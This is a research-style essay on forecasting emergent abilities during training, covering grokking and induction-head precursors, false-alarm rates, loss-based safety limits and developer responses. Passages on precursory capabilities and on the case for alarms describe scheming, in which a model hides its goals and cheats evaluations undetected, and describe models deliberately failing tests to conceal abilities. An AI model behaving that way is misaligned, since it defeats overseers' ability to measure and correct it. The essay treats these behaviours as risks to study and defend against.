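Nearly all the evidence for gradual growth comes from small networks or from circuits that researchers already understood. Researchers could test for it more widely by copying a checkpoint from the plateau and training each copy on the same data in a different order. The copies should change at about the same time if the component is already growing steadily, but at widely varying times if the transition depends on a chance jump. Researchers could also shrink the component and measure how much later the transition comes. In the example above, shrinking it from 0.1 to 0.001 should delay the transition by about 4,600 steps.

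If nobody had specified a transition in advance, researchers would have to wait until it happened to find the component, for instance by comparing the weights before and after. They could then measure how far earlier checkpoints had moved in that direction. Steady exponential growth would mean the warning had been there. To use it in a new run, researchers would also need to know how many other directions grow in the same way and then stop, since each could cause a false alarm.

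## What happened when warning signals were scored as forecasts?

Measuring how often a signal raises false alarms requires fixing an alarm rule, applying it to new runs and counting, because theory doesn't give the rate. Howe did this for a spectral probe that needs no labels and for the known precursor of one named ability, induction. Only the precursor performed well. Howe tested the probe on networks that grok and the precursor on small language models, which makes the comparison less direct.

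### Rules fixed in advance

Howe used one set of runs to choose every threshold and the best of several forecasters, then scored them on another set. A forecaster qualified only if it raised false alarms in at most 5 per cent of the negative runs. Each set also had to contain at least five negative runs. Howe added this minimum after a rule fitted with only one negative run gave a meaningless result. For the blind tests, Howe published the complete rule before training the new networks and then scored it once. The record of these commitments is Howe's own public code repository, not an independent registry.

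Negative runs are necessary because some systems always show the standard early warning signals but never go through a critical transition. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identified whole classes of such systems in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*. Howe's negative runs included some in which the network had learned the wrong structure ("structurally blocked") and others designed so that the ability could not form ("manufactured").

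### A probe that reacted to the treatment

The first half of the study uses 466 existing runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Howe had used two methods to change when many of these networks would grok, by a factor of up to about 100. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), a companion paper, describes both. The first, a norm clamp, holds the overall size of the weights at a chosen value. The second, a contrastive prior, is an extra training term that pulls together the network's representations of inputs in the same group.

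How the additions are grouped strongly affects whether and when networks grok. When Howe grouped additions by their answer, 22 of 30 networks grokked, but with random groups none of 20 did. Pairing each addition with its reverse (such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3) and clamping the norm typically made grokking come 17 times sooner. Runs with misleading groups can serve as negatives, but those networks may still grok later. When Howe grouped additions by the size of the numbers, one of 15 networks grokked, and some of the others were fairly accurate on unseen additions by the end. Howe concludes that these groups delay grokking far beyond the end of the run without ruling it out.

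At first, the label-free spectral probe gave a lead of 34,200 steps, more than three times the median lead of a forecaster that combined several measurements related to the mechanism of grokking. Howe then ran a confirmation test with criteria fixed beforehand, and the probe raised false alarms on new structurally blocked runs. In individual runs, it had largely been detecting Howe's intervention rather than approaching grokking.

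A probe can appear to forecast grokking when it is only detecting an intervention. As a simplified example, suppose untreated networks grok at step 20,000 and treated ones at step 1,200. A probe that reacts to the treatment at step 100 would sort the runs almost perfectly by when they will grok, without measuring any run's progress. It would probably also react to networks trained with random groups, which receive a similar treatment but never grok.

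### Why quiet monitors stopped working

The forecaster built from several measurements worked well on runs like those used to tune it. It gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay before grokking, with no false alarms on structurally blocked runs. On fresh runs, the lead was 18,000 steps.

When Howe tuned the forecaster on untreated runs and tested it on treated ones, most of the warning disappeared. The forecaster had avoided false alarms partly by checking the weight norm, because untreated networks grok only at certain norms. In the treated runs, a clamp held the norm at values where untreated networks never grok. The treated networks grokked anyway, so the check suppressed correct alarms.

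A simpler probe that measured only the content of the representations still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning on the treated runs, but it tended to give false alarms when unsuccessful runs resembled successful ones. Howe then combined it with a range of workable norms taken from earlier experiments on the mechanism, not fitted to the untreated runs. This version still gave 12,400 steps of warning and caught every grokking run.

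Knowing the mechanism wasn't always enough to forecast a transition. In one set of algorithmic runs, the blocked networks had all the relevant structure but still failed to generalise. They showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before grokking, and no forecaster could keep false alarms below 5 per cent. Thresholds also failed to transfer between arithmetic and digits in either direction.

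### Forecasting induction run by run

For the second half, Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and passages recur at varying distances. The event occurred when repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 nats in two evaluations in a row. The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

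Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm times ranked the runs almost perfectly by when induction appeared (rank correlation 0.977), with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training up to that point. A threshold on the ordinary training loss, which requires no knowledge of induction, achieved the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe had chosen that threshold with hindsight to get the best possible result.

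An alarm set for step 5,000 in every run would have preceded all 30 events by 650 to 2,400 steps, so a lead of 975 steps is not impressive in itself. The precursor is more useful than a fixed alarm because it narrows down when the event will happen. From the first 15 runs, Howe calculated a prediction interval 300 steps wide, while the events were spread over 1,750 steps. The precursor also raised no alarms in 15 runs set up so that the event would not happen, where a fixed alarm would have been wrong every time. Ten of these runs used text without repetition, and five used networks with only one layer, which cannot form the induction circuit.

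Howe then applied the rule to new networks under changed conditions:

| Test | What Howe changed | Events within the predicted interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Random seed only | 15 of 15 | None in the 15 negatives |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | New statistics for token pairs | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test | New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

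Howe had revised the rule before the third blind test because further experiments showed that a fixed lead of 975 steps would not always hold. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the event:

event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

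A change that slows all learning equally would leave this ratio the same, which may be part of the explanation. Howe hypothesizes that different things the network could learn compete for influence over the weights.

The third test was easier to pass than the other two because the revised rule allows a wider interval. It places the event between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,480, more than four times as wide as the original 300 steps.

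### A language built to defeat the rule

The first set of negative runs turned out to be an easy test of the rule. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even in text without repetition, but a network can predict that text without attending to earlier tokens, so the score never rose above 0.061. Howe therefore used the language mentioned earlier, in which the previous token is useful in itself, and said beforehand that the rule would probably fail there.

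Used alone, the precursor gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was blocked, crossing its threshold between steps 650 and 4,400. An early, partial improvement on repeated text, also used alone, gave false alarms in two of ten runs. Requiring both signals at the same evaluation eliminated the false alarms. In the ten runs where induction could form, the combined alarms came in exactly the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

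This fix required knowing more about the target, because measuring partial improvement on repeated text requires knowing that copying is the ability to test for. The early improvement may also have determined when the combined alarm went off, since previous-token heads form early in this language. In the first language, that improvement was almost uncorrelated with timing (rank correlation −0.03). Which half of the rule matters more may therefore depend on the text.

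The combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 manufactured negative runs. That is a good result, but if we treat the runs as comparable, the underlying false-alarm rate could still be almost 9 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 negative runs without an alarm.

The study covers only one ability with a known precursor, in tiny networks trained on artificial languages. The precursor also appears before the ability in the public Pythia and OLMo models, but they can't show whether the rule predicts differences between runs. The five Pythia series that Howe examined used the same batch size and context length, and induction appeared at about 2.1 billion tokens in all of them.

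### Sorting runs and warning during them

The spectral diagnostic of Wang and colleagues is one of the few other signals with published false-alarm rates and lead times. They fitted a linear model to 19 percentiles of the correct answers' log-probabilities on 100 training examples over each stretch of 500 steps, and used the linear model's error as the signal. A developer could compute the same signal from per-token losses on ordinary text without naming a skill, but in the experiment every example came from the one task the network was learning.

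The researchers' chosen rule caught four of five grokking runs but also gave false alarms in six of 12 other runs. With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval is 21 to 79 per cent for the false-alarm rate and 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead. The result also depends on what the researchers measured. In a separate comparison on four grokking runs, log-probabilities gave two alarms before grokking and two after it. The network's raw output scores gave three alarms, all late, and its internal representations gave none.

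The linear model had about a 93 per cent chance of scoring a random grokking run higher than a random non-grokking one. On another set of 22 runs, the total size of the weights achieved 98 per cent, while the linear model's peak error achieved 41 per cent, worse than guessing. The two figures for the linear model come from different scoring methods. Weight decay probably explains why weight size did so well, because it affects both the weights and whether networks grok in time. Networks with a weight decay of 1 grokked after about 3,400 steps on average, while those without it averaged only about 33 per cent accuracy on unseen examples after 6,000. Weight size may therefore have reflected the training settings, much as Howe's spectral probe reflected the intervention.

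When Wang and colleagues used both signals as alarms during training, their ranking reversed. They set each threshold to allow a 50 per cent false-alarm rate on one group of runs, then applied it to another. Weight size, which had sorted finished runs almost perfectly, triggered no alarms. Alarms based on the linear model's error preceded grokking in three of the four runs that grokked, with a median lead of about 274 steps.

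### When the signal settles after the event

Measurements taken at the transition can also mislead researchers about how the signal behaves. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, audited the effective rank of the embedding, the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. Other studies sometimes treat this rank at the moment of grokking as a property of the finished solution. Truong trained simple networks on modular addition and multiplication for 200,000 steps, with six random seeds for each of 16 combinations of task and weight norm.

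The rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value. In networks that grokked quickly on addition, it fell from about 50 to about 7. It typically took another 17,000 or 18,000 steps to settle, about as long as grokking had taken. In a transformer, the rank at grokking was only 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value, but the median delay was about 27,000 steps. An alarm triggered only once the rank settled would therefore come long after grokking. Spectral entropy, which Truong and colleagues measured on the representations, can fall before grokking, so the timing depends on what researchers measure.

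An alarm triggered by partial compression could also fail, because the amount of compression that precedes grokking can vary with a network's design. In a smaller experiment, Truong added only layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a network's internal values, and the share of the compression completed before grokking dropped from 87 to 25 per cent. Suppose the rank starts at 100 and ends at 10 in both versions. Grokking would then occur at a rank of about 22 without layer normalisation and about 78 with it. An alarm set to go off when the rank fell to 50 would warn of grokking in the first network but come too late in the second.

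Truong's audit leaves out runs that never fully generalise, flags runs that are too short to judge, and checks that the final value has stopped moving. The last check is needed because some simple networks collapsed a second time well after grokking, with the rank dropping from about 22 to about 4. If the rise in accuracy were the only event, an alarm before that second collapse would count as false even though the network was about to reorganise. The audit also exposed a mistake of Truong's own. With five settings of the weight norm, the time of compression on addition seemed to follow the norm closely (rank correlation 0.95), but with nine the correlation fell to 0.29.

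### Did knowing the content make the difference?

Howe's results suggest that knowing the induction circuit helped. It provided an early event to watch for, a way to block the ability in the negative runs, and a fix when the first rule failed. Similarly, Truong cites a grokking study in which a measure of the known circuit for modular addition reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking, whereas the general measure of rank settled long afterwards.

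But knowing what to look for doesn't guarantee advance notice. Nghiem and colleagues chose which traits to measure beforehand, yet only four of their 24 alarms in runs that became dangerous came early, and the median lead time was zero. Howe's bare precursor was based on a well-understood circuit, but it also failed in every blocked run of the second language.

The case against label-free signals is also weaker than Howe's results suggest. Howe tested one family of label-free probes, on runs where large interventions made it easy to detect the wrong thing. The training loss was the only label-free signal Howe tested on the language models where the named precursor succeeded. Other label-free signals have rarely been tested on enough negative runs to show how well they work. When Xu trained with weight decay, for example, only one of 13 runs on SCAN and one of 16 on the bracket task failed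 to grok. Howe also picked an ability whose precursor researchers had known about for years, which gave the named forecaster an unusual advantage.

Knowing the circuit made Howe's forecast of induction reliable. It is still unknown whether a label-free signal could do as well on the same runs.

### Hiding the skills from the forecaster

A fair test could use the two teams proposed earlier, with only the judges knowing the target. Its rules could follow those in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026), a paper on predicting which medical research topics will grow. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster must fix the date, the list of candidates, the rule for success and the comparison with chance. A cryptographic fingerprint then proves that nobody changed the predictions later.

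How well a detector appears to perform depends on what it is compared with. In Gracia's test on past data, the detector filled 85 of 120 places with successes. Topics drawn at random from the whole database filled 1.8, while topics drawn at random from the detector's own candidates filled 26.7. Gracia, whose company built the detector, developed it with these outcomes already known, so the real tests are six sealed lists due to be judged in 2029 and 2030. Gracia also measured how well the best of many methods could score by luck. With the outcomes shuffled, it filled up to 47 places. Researchers who try many signals, layers and window sizes need to correct for the same effect.

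For training runs, one team could prepare a pool of 20 artificial skills and plant a random half of them in each run. It would replace each omitted skill with similar text from which the skill can't be learned, as Howe did by removing repetition. A second team would use only task-agnostic signals, without knowing the pool, and seal its alarm rule before the run. It would then seal each alarm as it occurred, along with the period in which it expected a change.

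Runs in which a skill does not appear would show how many alarms are due to other changes. Suppose that in 80 per cent of runs where the skill appears, an alarm comes within the 1,000 steps beforehand. If alarms also occur during the same steps in 70 per cent of matched runs without the skill, only about 10 percentage points can be due to the skill. Without the matched runs, the forecaster would seem to have an 80 per cent success rate.

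The planting team should vary the learning rate, weight decay and frequency of each skill independently of which skills it plants. A signal that only reacts to the training settings would then have no advantage, and an alarm that always fires at the same step would do badly because the skills would appear at very different times. Some runs should contain the components of a skill but no way to learn the combination, like the blocked runs in Howe's second language. A third team, told what the skills are, could build named forecasters for the same runs. Comparing its results with the second team's would show how much knowing the skills helps.

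Artificial skills may be more abrupt than natural ones, so success here would not guarantee success on ordinary text. But a first version should need little compute. Billa's eight-task experiment would mainly need extra runs with some tasks left out, and Howe ran all the experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

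## What does this mean for early warning of novel or unmeasured abilities?

Researchers who plant skills in a training run know what the model might learn. The developer of a new frontier model has no list of the abilities it might gain, and may miss one because nobody tested for it, because nobody thought of it, or because it appears only after training, when people give the model tools, find a better prompt or combine skills it already had.

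### Untested, unimagined and assembled later

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that developers may be unaware of most of what a finished model can do. A language model accepts any input, so whole areas of competence can stay hidden until someone happens to ask about them. To illustrate this, the researchers asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they consider inappropriate. Testing can lag even when a danger has already been identified. According to CSET, it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run trials of whether the model helped people plan biological attacks.

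A signal measured during training could help reveal an untested ability if the ability formed abruptly. The signal would show when the change happened, and comparing the checkpoints before and after it might suggest what to test. If the ability grew slowly over the whole run, there would be no transition to detect.

The main reason to want a task-agnostic signal is to detect abilities that nobody has thought of, but someone still has to identify the ability behind the signal. For example, a crosscoder might show that a few dozen new features are active on certain texts, and people would then have to work out what those features let the model do.

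Training-time signals can't detect abilities that people create after training. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematics with no further training. Discovering this trick doesn't change the weights, so measurements of the weights don't change either. The same problem arises when people combine skills. Suppose a model learns to read machine code at step 20,000 and to follow long plans at step 90,000, and a customer later writes software that has it do both. A good signal might have detected each skill as it formed, but nothing in the training run corresponds to the combination.

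### Safety policies built on lists

AI companies mostly prepare for dangerous abilities by specifying them in advance. A frontier safety policy is a company's written commitment to test its models for certain capabilities and to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists the thresholds in two of these policies. Anthropic's covered autonomous AI research and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's covered biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Companies generally check such thresholds before a model's public release, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends also checking them before staff use the model internally.

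A list can work well for the abilities on it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. The threshold describes a model that, given "the right tools and access", can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because the threshold specified an ability, OpenAI knew which further evaluations to run and what kind of abuse to guard against. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent in compute overhead. That overhead would be harder to justify for a warning that something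 unspecified in the model was about to change.

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, allowed for dangers that were not on its list. As Pistillo and Stix (2024) point out in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, OpenAI promised to "continually" identify and analyse unknown categories of catastrophic risk. In practice, this means adding a category to the list once somebody has thought of it.

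Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and they want warnings to come earlier. They propose that developers report "precursory capabilities" to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests find them. They define these as "but for" skills, without which a more dangerous ability would be impossible. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires hand–eye coordination. Precursory capabilities are themselves abilities, unlike the precursors that Howe and others look for inside a network.

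The worked example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't share. The model first needs to be able to reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can reason that others might restrain it, then that it should hide its goals from them, and then it can hide them. At the dangerous end, it can cheat on evaluations undetected. A developer would test for each step and report how far along the model was.

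Tracking the precursory capabilities that a dangerous ability depends on would give earlier and more informative warnings than a single threshold, but only for dangers that someone has already named, because the analysis works backwards from the final ability. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers use event trees to trace how an accident could unfold in a plant whose design they know, but nobody has a comparable plan of a neural network. Precursory capabilities are also necessary but not sufficient, so a model could have every listed component and still lack the dangerous ability.

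Measuring the most basic components of abilities could give some protection against dangers no one has named. A model's reasoning about itself, for example, probably contributes to many abilities besides scheming, so a sudden improvement in it would be a reason to test widely. But because it contributes to so many abilities, the improvement would give little idea of which ones will follow. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) suggests that standards bodies draw up a common taxonomy for all companies to use. This would make the companies' reports comparable, but anything missing from the taxonomy would be missing from every company's reports.

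### The average loss as a warning for policymakers

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should track how well their base models predict unseen text and use the result to inform shared safety standards. The proposed measure is log-perplexity, the average per-token loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), which doesn't require a list of abilities specified in advance.

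Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on the company's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as saying that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His warning covers unspecified abilities, but it concerns the next generation of models, not the next thousand steps of a training run. It would also be hard to score as a forecast because "transformative" has no agreed definition.

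Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that a model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. They compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. In their clearest example, three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent, while the loss improved smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

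Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models, plotted by release date. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's models would have taken almost 11 months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02 at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

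If successive models differ more than they used to, tests designed for the last one are more likely to be out of date, and there is less time to write new ones. A safety team should therefore start writing tests earlier and allow for larger surprises. How long the acceleration will last depends on its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve may be a one-off catch-up. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

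The acceleration doesn't show which abilities are coming, because a single skill barely changes the average loss. If each new skill lowered it by 0.002 nats, a fall of 0.156 nats would correspond to 78 new skills a year instead of 11, but slightly better predictions everywhere could produce the same fall without any new skill. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so an ability that doesn't help to predict code wouldn't affect the result.

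### What the loss misses

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan replied for Anthropic and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which are listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the evaluation. A limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

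The summary also gives the losses of several OpenAI models next to a general index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, with almost the same loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a safety team that relied on loss would have worried about GPT-4.5 instead of o3. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training.

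Losses are also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a model's total loss on a passage is 900 nats, its average loss is 0.90 nats per token when the passage is split into 1,000 tokens and 0.69 when it is split into 1,300. The lower figure would put the model inside Pachocki's window even though its abilities are the same. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, and several people at OpenAI replied that such adjustments were easy. Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily make perplexity worse while losing very little of the abilities it cares about.

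These are serious objections to using loss as a legal or contractual limit. They matter less for an internal warning, since a developer has little reason to deceive itself and can keep the tokens and test data fixed. But a warning based on loss would still cover only pretraining, and it would not identify which abilities might appear.

### What could a developer do with such an alarm?

Saving more checkpoints is the cheapest response. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. A developer could save a copy every 100 steps and keep only the latest 20, which would take up 40 terabytes. If an alarm went off, the developer would keep those 20 copies permanently.

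With this arrangement, the alarm doesn't need to come before the change. An alarm 500 steps late would still leave 15 checkpoints from before the change and several from after it, so live detection is almost as good as a forecast for preserving evidence. Several of the signals described earlier can plausibly detect changes live, and a false alarm just uses some extra storage.

The developer could also test more widely, at greater cost, by running every available test on the checkpoints before and after the alarm, including tests normally reserved for finished models. It could also compare the checkpoints' outputs on thousands of varied prompts, as Arnold and colleagues suggest. However, existing tests would detect only abilities that somebody had already thought to test for, and a change in outputs wouldn't necessarily reflect a new ability.

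Automated searches go further because they generate the tests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use one model as a scientist. It proposes a new kind of task and a way to score it, tries the task on the model under study, and uses the results so far to propose something different. They applied this to models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and got thousands of distinct tasks, which they grouped into dozens of broader areas of ability and failure, some of them surprising. People who judged the same answers largely agreed with the automatic scores.

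Lu and colleagues studied finished models, but a developer could use the same kind of search to compare two checkpoints and look for tasks that only the later one can do. Many apparent discoveries would be due to chance. If both checkpoints succeed at a borderline task half the time, testing each one once will make the ability look new a quarter of the time. With five attempts each, the chance that the later checkpoint always succeeds and the earlier one always fails is about 1 in 1,000. More fundamentally, the search is limited to tasks the scientist can come up with. The scientist probably covers more ground than a human team, but it might never test for an ability far beyond its own understanding, or might score it wrongly. CSET also notes that evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

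A pause is the most expensive response. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Stopping for three days would cost about $14 million, though the chips could do other work in the meantime. If one alarm in 20 preceded an ability that mattered, the developer would spend almost $290 million on pauses for each such ability. That might still be worthwhile if the ability were dangerous enough, but it isn't clear what would end the pause. A developer can respond to an alarm about hacking by testing for hacking and strengthening its defences, but no particular test result would justify continuing after an alarm about an unknown change. Stein-Perlman makes a similar objection to pacing by capability limits in general, arguing that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

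An alarm that doesn't identify which ability may be emerging justifies easy, reversible responses much better than it justifies a pause. Developers could save checkpoints after every alarm, search for new abilities after the strongest alarms, and pause only if the search found a worrying one.

### Judging alarms when there is only one run

A developer needs to know the false-alarm rate to set a sensible threshold. The developer of a frontier model has one run and no negative runs, so it can't measure that rate directly. It could calibrate on smaller models, but Howe's thresholds often failed to transfer even between small networks, and the label-free probe seemed excellent only until it was tested on new negative runs.

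One way around this is to set the alarm threshold by how many alarms a team can investigate, instead of by a false-alarm rate. If the team has the capacity for ten thorough searches during a run, it can set the threshold to produce about ten alarms and adjust it as the run proceeds. This limits the work spent on false alarms, though it doesn't make the alarms correct.

The team could also test whether the alarms are useful by running ten more searches at randomly chosen steps. Each search would compare a checkpoint with one from 1,000 steps earlier, and the judges wouldn't know which searches had followed an alarm. If new abilities turned up in eight of the ten searches after alarms and in two of the ten random ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the alarms' favour about 1 per cent of the time. With six against four, chance would do so about a third of the time,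 and the team would have little reason to keep using the signal.

Random searches would only partly replace negative runs. They can show that alarms lead to more discoveries than chance would, but they can't show that a particular unexplained alarm was false. They would also double the cost, but would give the developer an estimate of how often new abilities appear in a large run.

### Better alarms or broader tests?

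The strongest argument for putting money into tests is that a model usually keeps an ability once it has learned it, so a late test will still find it. Suppose a developer runs a broad set of tests every 10,000 steps. The tests will find an ability they cover about 5,000 steps after it forms, on average. A perfect alarm that signals a new ability without identifying it would only remove that delay. If the tests cover only 30 per cent of the abilities that matter, the alarm would still leave the other 70 per cent undiscovered, whereas doubling the coverage would leave 40 per cent.

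A delay of 5,000 steps may do little harm during pretraining, because the model is only predicting text and nobody has released it. The delay matters more if staff are already using the checkpoints, or during reinforcement learning, when models may run programs and use tools. Researchers have tested task-agnostic signals almost entirely on pretraining and on small networks learning artificial tasks. RankMe reversed direction when reinforcement learning began, so a rule tuned on earlier training might be useless when speed matters most.

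There are also good arguments for the alarms, including that tests are becoming less dependable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, and Pistillo and Stix include lying about one's own capabilities among the later steps towards scheming. A model can hide an ability by deliberately failing a test. A signal computed from the model's weights, or from its loss on ordinary text, doesn't depend on its test answers, but nobody has shown that such a signal would reveal the hidden ability.

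Some signals could also make tests broader. If per-token losses or susceptibilities showed that an unusual group of texts had suddenly become easier to predict, testers could start with an area that their list might never have included. Even a vague indication of what has changed is more useful than an earlier alarm that gives no indication at all.

On current evidence, most of the money should go to broader testing. Developers should still record signals that need little compute, such as per-token loss on a fixed and varied set of texts. This takes only a forward pass, and without the data nobody can find out whether the signals work at scale. Signals that need much more compute, such as the LLC or a crosscoder trained on many checkpoints, are easier to justify for investigating a change after a test or a low-compute signal has pointed to it.

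Abilities that people assemble after training need a different kind of monitoring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they allocate computing power, and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. A new skill, a better prompt or a better set of tools would probably raise the share of research done by AI, even if nobody had named the ability beforehand. But the share would rise only once people were already using the ability, and it covers just one of the areas where an unforeseen ability could matter.
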